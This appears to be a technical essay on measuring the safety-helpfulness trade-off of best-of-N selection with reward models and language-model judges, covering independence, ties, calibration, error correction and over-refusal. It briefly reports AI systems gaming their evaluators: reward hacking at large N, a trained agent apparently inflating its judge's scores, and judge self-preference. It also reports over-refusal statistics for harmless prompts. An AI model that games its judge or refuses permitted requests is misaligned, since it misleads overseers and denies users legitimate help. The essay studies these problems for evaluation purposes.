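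Independence can be hard to establish, because models can share training data or learn from each other's labels. Malik and colleagues trained some of their reward models on 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. If one of those models selects the responses, GPT-4o isn't an independent judge of them, even though it is a general language model rather than a reward model. The Skywork preference data they used comes from existing public datasets, so a model trained on it may share labels with a model from another organisation.

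Some errors are common to nearly all human preference data. Lambert and colleagues mention earlier work that found a strong correlation between a response's length and its reward. Selection with a larger λ may return more short refusals. If it does, two reward models that favour long answers would both overstate the loss of helpfulness.

A reward model's base network can also distort comparisons between systems. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models were slightly biased towards responses from their own base model or its relatives. This could skew a comparison between a Llama system and a Qwen system. It matters much less when comparing two values of λ with one base model, because the same network generated every candidate.

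An evaluator can be independent of the selector and still be inaccurate, as random scores would be. An evaluator from another organisation may define harm or helpfulness differently from the team that runs the system, and it would then measure the wrong thing even if it shared none of the selector's errors. The evaluator whose definitions match best is often trained on the same dataset as the selector, so the team may have to accept some shared error or collect new labels under its own definitions.

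An independent evaluator will usually measure a smaller effect of λ than the selector does. In the example with normal errors, it measures an effect half as large, which is correct, so a smaller effect is no reason to distrust the evaluator. If the two measure effects in opposite directions, as the Beaver reward model and GPT-5-mini did, they may be measuring different qualities or one of them may be wrong. Human labels on the responses that changed can show which is the case.

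## When language-model judges can be trusted as evaluators

The same language model can give different results as a judge depending on the question it is asked. GPT-4o-mini's flat scores in the best-of-N experiment came from separate ratings from 1 to 10. Other answer formats might have given different results for the same responses. The verdicts below are invented and cover three changes that a larger λ could cause for the grocery-store question.

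| Old response → new response | Harmlessness, 1–10 | Safe? | Probability of harm | Which is safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step plan → refusal that mentions food banks | 2 → 9 | no → yes | 0.97 → 0.03 | the new one |
| Vague tips → refusal that mentions food banks | 6 → 9 | yes → yes | 0.40 → 0.03 | the new one |
| Refusal that mentions food banks → bare refusal | 9 → 9 | yes → yes | 0.03 → 0.02 | tie |

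The yes/no verdict records only the first change, because both responses in the second fall on the same side of the judge's boundary. The rating and the probability show the size of both changes. The comparison counts both as equal wins, although the first change removed far more harm. In the third row, safety barely changes but the response becomes less useful, which a judge asked only about harm can't detect.

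### Asking about helpfulness and harm separately

A judge can give both scores in one call or each score in a separate call. In a single call, the model sees the first score when it writes the second, and it may adjust the second to match. Separate calls remove that influence at twice the cost, but the judge still reads the same response both times. For both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, the judge's two ratings correlated strongly even though it had separate instructions for each.

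A simple model shows how merging affects a measurement of λ. Let h be a response's helpfulness and s its harmlessness, and suppose that a share w of each leaks into the other's rating:

helpfulness rating = (1 − w)h + ws

harmlessness rating = (1 − w)s + wh

If raising λ adds one point of harmlessness and removes one point of helpfulness, the harmlessness rating rises by 1 − 2w and the helpfulness rating falls by the same amount. The ratings therefore show half of the trade-off when w = 0.25 and none of it when w = 0.5. If raising λ reduces harm without reducing helpfulness, both ratings rise, and the higher λ appears to have made the responses more helpful. GPT-4's ratings of Kim and colleagues' models look more like this second case.

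Clearer instructions may reduce w, but the evidence is weak because Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge and the base model along with the wording.

### What a written rubric changes

A rubric can also deliberately make one score depend on the other. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve the safety of search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries and answer from what they find. The judge, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, used a single prompt to label each response safe or unsafe and to score only the safe ones for helpfulness, from 1 to 4. Under the rubric, a helpful answer to a harmful request can explain the legal position or the risks, or suggest a safer alternative, without giving operational details.

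With this rubric, the refusal that mentions food banks should score higher than the bare refusal. If the instruction is only "rate helpfulness", the ranking depends on how the judge interprets helpfulness.

Scoring helpfulness only for safe responses can mislead comparisons between values of λ, because the set of safe responses changes with λ. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are safe at λ = 0, with an average helpfulness of 3, and a larger λ replaces the other 40 with bare refusals that score 1. Average helpfulness among safe responses falls to 2.2, although no safe response got worse. If unsafe responses count as zero instead, the average rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

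Something similar may have happened in Zhan and colleagues' results. On WildTeaming, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, an agent trained only to answer correctly gave safe responses 8.5% of the time, and these had an average helpfulness of 2.69. After SafeSearch training, 84.3% of responses were safe, with an average helpfulness of 2.46. If unsafe responses are counted as zero, average helpfulness instead rose from about 0.23 to 2.07. Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a trade-off curve has to use the same one throughout.

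Some evidence also suggests that a judge with a rubric can detect excessive caution. Zhan and colleagues ran their agents on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. Removing the helpfulness score from the training reward raised refusals from 12.1% to 27.3% and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average helpfulness score from 3.49 to 2.96. But the untrained agent also scored 3.49, though it refused only 5.4% of the prompts. Either the judge's scores reflected only the larger increase in refusals, or the agent trained on its helpfulness scores had learned to get slightly higher scores from it.

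### Ties and within-prompt correlation

The most detailed study of judges in best-of-N is *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). It tested a judge on four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The judge rated each response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. These ratings measured overall quality, so the results may be different for safety.

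Landesberg compared the ratings with a set of reference labels. Across all responses, the correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. He then subtracted each prompt's average rating from its ratings and its average label from its labels, leaving only differences among the four candidates, and the correlation dropped to 0.27.

The difference arises because most of the variation lies between prompts. Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model, and a judge can recognise this without being able to tell the candidates apart. Between-prompt differences made up 74% of the variance in the ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation splits into two parts:

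r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r(between) + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r(within)

With r(within) = 0.27 the second part is only about 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 comes from agreement about prompts.

Selection depends only on the second part. Landesberg measures success by recovery, the improvement over random picking divided by the improvement that perfect picking would bring. The judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

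In an idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that the ratings and true qualities within a prompt both follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. A candidate with rating S then has an expected quality of ρS, so the top-rated candidate's expected quality is ρ times the expected top rating. The expected top rating equals the expected quality of the best candidate, because ratings and qualities have the same distribution. Recovery is the top-rated candidate's expected quality divided by the best candidate's, which is ρ. This predicts a recovery of 27% for Landesberg's judge, not far above the measured 21%.

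Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available ratings, and it gave the same rating to both responses in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses tied for the top rating, so the choice between them was random.

Adding more levels to the scale might not help much. In Landesberg's simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous ratings, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5. Most of the ties in the real data must therefore come from the judge reusing a few numbers for similar responses. Asking for each rating five times and averaging the results reduces ties more. In a test on 500 prompts, it cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, although the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In another test, on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think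 step by step before rating lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

An easy test set hides these weaknesses. Landesberg's data include a fifth response to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including those responses raises the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge is no better at separating the other four. A safety judge tested on obvious attacks and plain refusals would look better than it is for the same reason.

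### Who made the reference labels

A correlation with reference labels means little unless the reader knows who or what produced the labels. Landesberg describes the ones he uses as stored scores from an earlier project and doesn't name their source. He also writes that a separate test with a model's labels shows the problem is "not specific to human labels", which suggests that people produced the main labels.

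*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), the earlier project's own paper, describes what appear to be the same responses, from five set-ups of Meta's Llama models on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. In that paper, the reference labels came from GPT-5 and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, but the later paper lists the same dated version of GPT-5 as the judge.

If GPT-5 had produced both columns, a correlation of 0.47 would mean its ratings were barely consistent. It seems more likely that the main ratings came from GPT-4.1-nano, and several other numbers in the later paper fit this. Landesberg found correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts between GPT-4.1-nano's ratings and GPT-5.2's labels, almost the same as in the main result. Recovery in that test was only 2%, which fits less well. GPT-5.2's own ratings correlate at 0.87 with the stored labels.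 In a small test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain, while the same kind of ratings reportedly recovered 21.0% in the main test. Confirming the source of the main ratings would require the original records.

The distinction between overall and within-prompt correlation holds either way because it is arithmetic. But the results measure agreement with a stronger model rather than with people, which affects Landesberg's comparison of five judges on about 500 of the prompts.

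| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Pairs tied | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

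GPT-5.2 performs far better than the other judges, but some of its lead may come from its similarity to the model that probably made the labels, since it is the judge most closely related to that model. Being from OpenAI isn't enough to produce such a lead, as GPT-4.1-mini does slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on recovery. Llama-3.3-70B may have been at a disadvantage because it was rating responses that it or a closely related model had written.

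GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the labels about equally often when they expressed a preference. GPT-5.2's advantage is that it expressed one much more often, presumably including on pairs that were harder to judge.

Recovery stays within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, as the idealised calculation predicts. The within-prompt correlation is therefore a useful first estimate of recovery, but it can be far off. Landesberg also ran a pilot in which all four candidates came from one model, as they do in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment. In that pilot, the overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be considerably higher.

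### When comparing responses in pairs helps

Because ties hide so much, an obvious remedy is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs.

| Format | Pairs tied | Recovery with two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The separate ratings were tied on 3,662 pairs where the labels favoured one response. Direct comparison picked a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% on the pairs with the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% on those with the largest.

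Landesberg attributes the improvement to the format because he lists GPT-5 as the judge in both rows. If the separate ratings came from GPT-4.1-nano, the table compares a weak judge with a strong one as well as two formats, and the strong judge, GPT-5, also supplied the labels. The improvement from the format alone could then be much smaller.

A stricter test by Landesberg supports the same conclusion. For each prompt, the judge compared every pair of the four candidates, and Landesberg picked the response that did best overall.

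| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, four ratings | Recovery, six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

With each judge, the comparisons recovered less and used more than twice as many tokens. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the samples are small and GPT-4.1-mini's 26.2% is well below the 43.6% it reached on the larger sample. The results do show that a judge with few ties can still pick worse responses, because it may choose wrongly when forced to decide.

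Cost also grows quickly with the number of candidates. A pool of 20 needs 20 ratings but 190 comparisons.

Measuring λ takes fewer comparisons, because the judge only has to compare the old and new responses on prompts where the selection changed. If it changed on 100 of 1,024 prompts, each question needs 100 comparisons, or 200 if each pair is judged in both orders to guard against a preference for the first response. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts can't distort the result.

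The question still has to be specific. Asking which response is better produces the single overall verdict that separate scores were meant to avoid, so the judge should compare the responses on helpfulness in one call and on harmfulness in another. These comparisons produce a win rate, which doesn't measure how much harm was removed, because ten trivial improvements raise it more than one prevented disaster.

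### A judge that selects and a judge that measures averages

Landesberg's results mostly concern a judge that picks the response a user will see. Measuring the effect of λ is easier in one respect, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over a thousand prompts. When the judge selects a response for each prompt, a wrong choice on one prompt isn't offset by choices on others. Landesberg makes this distinction too and recommends overall agreement for comparing whole systems.

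In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, raw GPT-4.1-nano scores were good for ordering systems but useless for estimating how good any of them was. Averages of the scores put two systems in the right order 90.9% of the time, though this is less impressive because four of the ten possible comparisons involved a deliberately unhelpful system. The 95% confidence intervals around those averages contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions.

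An evaluation of λ falls between the two tasks because it reports averages but is meant to measure the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The prompt's effect on the judge's score cancels in that difference, as does the arbitrary zero of a cost model. The between-prompt agreement that accounts for most of the 0.47 is therefore no more useful here than in selection.

Weak within-prompt agreement harms the difference less than it harms selection. In Landesberg's main data, a response 1 point better than its rivals on the reference scale was rated only 0.18 points higher on average. If that rate also holds for the responses swapped when λ changes, a real improvement of 0.10 would appear as 0.018. That would be hard to see on most plots, but 1,024 prompts would be enough to detect it if the rating differences had a standard deviation of 0.15.

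Ties also matter less for averages, because each tie only adds a difference of zero for one prompt. But if most prompts tie because the judge can't detect the improvement, averaging won't reveal it.

Judge errors that change with λ are especially dangerous. If the judge overrates bare refusals more than other responses, and a larger λ returns more of them, the measured difference between λ values is wrong. Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Landesberg and Narayan saw a bias of this kind. They adjusted GPT-4.1-nano's scores so that the averages matched the reference labels for an ordinary Llama system. The adjusted scores were right on average for three other systems, but 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a deliberately unhelpful one.

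Self-preference is a related risk. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers to programming problems by 0.065 on average, even after adjustment. This bias, like a reward model's bias towards related models, matters less when comparing values of λ than when comparing base models.

### Agreement with people on safety

Neither of those studies tested safety, but Zhan and colleagues did on a small scale. They sampled 64 responses from each of three collections of harmful requests, labelled all 192 by hand as safe or unsafe, and scored the safe ones for helpfulness. The models they tested against these labels included Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, which does not score helpfulness.

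| Evaluator | Safety labels matching people | Agreement on helpfulness (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.1% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.3% | 0.55 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.50 means they order three pairs in four the same way. The judges were therefore much closer to people on whether a response was safe than on how helpful it was. The gap of 5.2 points between the two judges amounts to ten responses, so another sample could easily narrow it. Zhan and colleagues also don't report how often two people would have agreed on these labels.

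SafeSearch used GPT-OSS-20B both to reward the agent in training and to evaluate the result, then rescored the larger of its two agents with Claude Sonnet 4. Under GPT-OSS-20B's scoring, SafeSearch cut harmful responses by more than 90% compared with the agent trained only for correct answers. Under Claude's scoring, the cuts on the three collections were 79%, 85% and 83%. The reduction is large under both judges, but larger under the one that supplied the training reward. Training against that judge may explain the difference, but Claude may also be stricter.

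People also disagree about borderline responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses from models in the last stage of safety training, including many on which automatic judges disagreed. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about responses that one judge had passed as safe and another had flagged. Only 13.3% of those were harmful according to the final human label, so disagreement between two judges is weak evidence that the lenient one was wrong.

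Judges can also share mistakes. Ten of the responses that the first judge had confidently passed were harmful by the final label. GPT-4o-mini caught none, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one. Ten cases from one training set-up are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that agreement among several models doesn't prove a response safe. GPT-5.6 Sol did raise fewer false alarms than GPT-4o-mini. It flagged 25.8% of the harmless responses that the first judge found uncertain, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1%. GPT-4o-mini also judged the best-of-N responses in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, where false alarms at that rate could hide an improvement in borderline answers.

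A response's style can also cause judging errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, many responses began like a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A large general model counted 310 such responses as harmful, while the safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of them unsafe. No person checked these labels, but verdicts that depend on the opening words would be a serious problem for measuring λ, because a larger λ favours responses that look like refusals. However, when Lee and colleagues appended claims of safety or authority to harmful responses, their main judge rarely changed its verdicts.

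The evidence on how length affects judges is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan found that taking response length into account improved the ordering of systems from 91.8% to 94.4%, which suggests that the judge's scores partly reflected length. Landesberg, apparently using the same responses, found no systematic effect of length on the judge's errors. Bare refusals are short, so it is worth checking how length affects a judge's scores before using the judge to compare values of λ.

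### Probabilities and yes/no verdicts

A judge that gives a yes/no verdict could usually provide a confidence level too. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of discarding this information. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning. In some runs, the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was one minus the probability of harm. In others, it was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They ran each version twice.

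| Reward | Successful attacks on HarmBench after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 28.7% |
| Probability | 4.0% and 15.3% |
| Yes/no verdict | 16.3% and 16.7% |

Judged by HarmBench alone, a public set of harmful requests, both rewards worked, though the second run with the probability reward was hardly better than the runs with the yes/no reward. The rewards differed more clearly in how often Jev confidently passed as safe responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful. In the main pair of runs, this rate fell under the probability reward, in one of them from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Under the yes/no reward it rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A later breakdown showed a significant rise only on medical and mental-health prompts, where a second reference judge showed no significant change.

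A verdict makes a poor training signal because the method draws eight responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the other seven, so the model learns nothing when all eight rewards are equal. This happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the yes/no reward and for 70–75% with the probability. Likewise, a best-of-N selector that used verdicts would have to choose at random among the responses marked safe.

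Lee and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that average probabilities measure the effect of λ better than a count of verdicts. But average probabilities probably are the better measure if they are accurate, because they estimate the share of harmful responses and fall when responses become less likely to be harmful, even if none crosses the 0.5 threshold for an unsafe verdict. For example, if a larger λ lowers the probability of harm from 0.45 to 0.15 for each of 100 responses, the count of unsafe verdicts stays at zero, but the expected number of harmful responses falls from 45 to 15.

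This depends on the probabilities being accurate, which isn't a safe assumption for a general model. Landesberg compared two ways of getting a probability from a judge on 490 pairs of responses. The first reads off how likely the model was to write "A" or "B" as its answer. When this method gave response A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better in only 61% of cases. The second method asks the model to state the probability as a number. When the stated probabilities averaged 88%, A was better in 76% of cases. The mean error was 0.27 with the first method and 0.12 with the second.

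Most of the probabilities from the first method were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Averaging them is much like counting verdicts, so reporting the average to three decimal places makes it little more sensitive to λ.

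## Checking an evaluator and reporting the trade-off

A team can check an evaluator on the team's own responses before trusting the resulting trade-off curve. Human labels are the expensive part of the check, so the team starts by labeling the responses for which a label is most useful.

### Fix the pools and label what changed

An experimenter can measure the effect of λ by drawing the candidate pools once, saving them with their scores, and applying every value of λ to the same pools. Two settings can then differ only on prompts where the selector returns different responses. A language-model judge may rate the same text differently if it scores it twice, so it should score each distinct response once and reuse the score. This keeps the difference at zero wherever the two settings return the same response.

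Suppose raising λ changes 150 of 1,000 selections, and the judge's harmlessness rating rises by an average of 0.6 points on those. The average over all 1,000 rises by 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is hard to see on a ten-point axis. The rise is still detectable if every λ uses the same candidate pools. If the 150 changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the 0.09 is about 0.025. With a fresh pool for each λ, nearly all 1,000 responses would differ, the standard error would be about 0.063, and a rise of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

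Wachi and colleagues reused their saved responses when they varied N, shuffling each prompt's responses 100 times to form smaller pools. They averaged over the shuffles for each prompt before computing a standard error across prompts, because reshuffling doesn't add prompts. A team that has saved more candidates per prompt than it uses in deployment can do the same when varying λ.

Human raters should label the changed pairs before anyone sees the evaluator's scores for them. The raters see the old and new responses in random order, without the value of λ. They judge separately which response is more harmful and which is more helpful, and may answer "no difference" to either question. They also mark each response as safe or unsafe.

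If the raters mostly see no difference, an evaluator whose scores didn't change was right. If they judge the new response safer in 60 pairs and more harmful in 15, λ had a real effect, and an evaluator with flat scores missed it. The evaluator's within-prompt agreement with the raters on these responses is the share of those 75 pairs in which both favour the same response.

Labelling changed pairs also gives a more precise estimate when the labelling budget is small. Suppose that 40 of the 150 pairs go from unsafe to safe and 10 go the other way. The violation rate, which is the share of returned responses that are unsafe, then falls by 30 in 1,000, or 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.4. If the team had spent the same 300 labels on both settings' responses to 150 randomly chosen prompts, the interval would be about ±3.5, which is larger than the 3.0-point drop.

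Labeling the changed pairs measures only how much the violation rate changed. Some of the 850 unchanged responses may also be unsafe, so estimating the rate itself requires a random sample that includes them. If there are too many changed pairs to label, the team should label a random sample of them. Choosing the pairs on which two evaluators disagree would produce an unusually hard sample and a misleading total.

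### Test responses in all four combinations

When a judge's helpfulness and safety ratings correlate on ordinary responses, as they did in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, the judge may be merging the two qualities, or the helpful responses may really be safer. A small set of purpose-written responses can distinguish between these explanations. For each prompt, someone writes four responses: one helpful and safe, one helpful and unsafe, one unhelpful and safe, and one unhelpful and unsafe. This makes helpfulness and safety unrelated across the set.

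The ratings in this example are invented. The question is how to make lentil soup.

| Response | Helpfulness rating | Harmlessness rating |
|---|---|---|
| A clear recipe | 9 | 9 |
| The same recipe, followed by an insult to a religious group | 5 | 3 |
| "Put some lentils in a pot" | 3 | 8 |
| "Put some lentils in a pot", followed by the same insult | 1 | 2 |

The two responses with a real recipe have an average helpfulness rating of 7, and the other two average 2, so the quality of the recipe moves the rating by 5 points. The same calculation for the insult gives 3 points, although the insult doesn't change the cooking instructions. The harmlessness rating does better because the insult moves it by 6 points and the recipe by only 1.

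Suppose a larger λ made a response safer by as much as removing the insult did, and less helpful by 60% of the difference between the two recipes. Based on these numbers, the helpfulness rating would gain 3 points from the first change and lose 3 from the second, so the judge would report no loss of helpfulness.

Learned models need the same test. A cost model's score should depend strongly on the insult and hardly at all on the quality of the recipe. The opposite should be true of the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

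The set should also include harmful requests, since λ matters most there. But the team first has to decide whether a working plan for a harmful request counts as helpful. If it doesn't, no response to the shoplifting question can be both helpful and unsafe, so ordinary questions with a harmful addition are useful.

The four responses should have similar lengths and openings where possible, so that the evaluator can't sort them by style. A second person should confirm that each response belongs in its cell. Fifty prompts give 200 responses, enough to reveal a leak as large as the one in the table. An evaluator that fails on these clear cases shouldn't be used to measure the trade-off, but one that passes may still fail on close cases, so this test doesn't replace the labels on changed pairs.

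### Correct the counts for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 10% of the responses at λ = 0 are unsafe, the judge flags

0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17.0%.

If a larger λ halves the true rate to 5%, the judge flags 13.5%, so the reported rate falls by only about a fifth. Of those 13.5 points, 9.5 are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

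true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here, that gives (17.0 − 10) / 0.7 = 10% and (13.5 − 10) / 0.7 = 5%. The team estimates the two error rates from responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

The formula gives wrong answers if the error rates change with λ and the team uses one pair of rates throughout. For example, a larger λ returns more short refusals, which may contain fewer of the words that trigger false alarms. Suppose the true rate stays at 10% while the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 5%. The reported rate drops from 17.0% to 12.5%. Correcting both numbers with the old error rates gives 10% and 3.6%, so safety appears to improve when it hasn't. The correction enlarges the false drop from 4.5 points to 6.4 because it divides by 0.7.

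*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading an LLM judge's verdicts can be. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with an answer key, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
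|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one pair of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Human-label average adjusted by the judge (PPI++) | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it moved the estimate further from the truth, and the interval still excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the correction divides by J, and dividing by 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

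Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with intervals. But a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

The last row of the table uses PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

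estimate = human average on the labelled sample + k × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the labelled sample).

The weight k shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little damage. In biology, the method got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic version of such methods, with k = 1, becomes biased when unsafe responses are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. The Rogan-Gladen formula stays valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the team labelled a random sample at each λ, this bias isn't a concern and PPI++ is usually the safer choice. If it deliberately gathered extra unsafe responses, the Rogan-Gladen formula is easier to justify.

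Fiedler compared two different models, whereas two values of λ applied to the same pools share most of their responses, so the judge's overall error rates probably change less between them. The judge makes the same errors on the shared responses, and these cancel when one violation rate is subtracted from the other. But the measured difference comes entirely from the changed responses, where the errors may be very different. A label on an unchanged response counts towards the error rates at both settings, so checking each λ separately takes fewer labels than it seems. If people have labelled every changed pair, the difference in violation rate needs no correction.

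### Add harmless prompts that look risky

A system that refuses everything can look perfect on a test set of harmful requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites a defence that cut successful attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct to 5.46% but wrongly refused 75.96% of harmless prompts.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The team should run the same values of λ on XSTest or OR-Bench, which contain such prompts, and count the refusals. A bare refusal may get a lower cost score than a good answer, so over-refusal can look like an improvement if the team measures only average cost.

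In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, these rates were respectively 11.12% and 0.30% for Llama-3-8B, 0.80% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 40.70% and 11.70% for Airavata-7B. Across the models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03.

A model that refuses more than another is therefore not necessarily safer. Within a single model, though, the selector can only choose from the candidates that model wrote, so if the only low-cost ones are refusals, raising λ will make it return refusals.

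Automatic judges seem to be reliable at spotting refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different families, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 and whose unsafe-answer rates correlated at 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a set of hateful prompts, one judge rated 0.11% of answers unsafe and the other 1.12%. A judge can recognise a refusal without deciding whether anything is harmful. The GPT-5.1 instructions in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) make the task even easier by telling the judge that the request is harmless, which leaves the test's creators responsible for labelling the prompts correctly.

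The denominator of an over-refusal rate also needs checking. Al Hasan and Biswas give Llama-3-8B an over-refusal rate of 4.22% on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. But the XSTest rates in their table are multiples of 1/450, so they seem to have divided the refusals by all 450 prompts. If so, the model refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%.

Refusals of harmless prompts and unsafe responses to harmful ones belong in separate columns, because a combined average depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. Suppose a larger λ prevents unsafe responses to 3% of harmful requests but makes the system refuse 2% of harmless ones that look risky. If users send 20 such harmless requests for every harmful one, the system refuses 400 legitimate requests for every 30 unsafe responses it prevents. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm those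 30 responses would have caused.

### Choose the statistic

Different summaries of the same responses can support different conclusions about λ. In the next table, an independent cost model scores the responses to 100 prompts at λ = 0 and under three invented settings. A positive cost means the response is unsafe. The tail cost is the average of the five highest costs. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new response has a lower cost than the one at λ = 0, with ties counting as half.

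| Setting | Costs | Mean cost | Violation rate | Tail cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 90 at −4, 10 at 3 | −3.30 | 10% | 3 | – |
| A | 90 at −5, 10 at 3 | −4.20 | 10% | 3 | 95% |
| B | 95 at −4, 5 at 3 | −3.65 | 5% | 3 | 52.5% |
| C | 95 at −5, 5 at 10 | −4.25 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Setting A has an excellent win rate, but it only makes safe responses slightly safer and prevents no harm. Setting B halves the number of unsafe responses, although its mean and win rate are unimpressive. Setting C does well on everything except the tail cost, where it does poorly because its five remaining failures are much worse than any at λ = 0. A result like C is possible because the cost measured by an independent evaluator can rise with λ, even though the selector's own cost can't.

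Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with averages and cite their earlier work, in which they argue that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on whether it is judged by expected reward or win rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* found that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible expected reward, even with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when N is tuned.

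Sriraman and Block mainly study the win rate against a random response from the base model. They measure a reward model's error by how often it orders two such responses differently from the true reward. Even for win rate, too large an N causes reward hacking.

The earlier argument against best-of-N relied on rare responses with extreme rewards. If such responses make up 1% of what a system returns, they can change its expected reward by any amount, but its win rate by at most one percentage point. Sriraman and Block note that this is why the argument fails for win rate.

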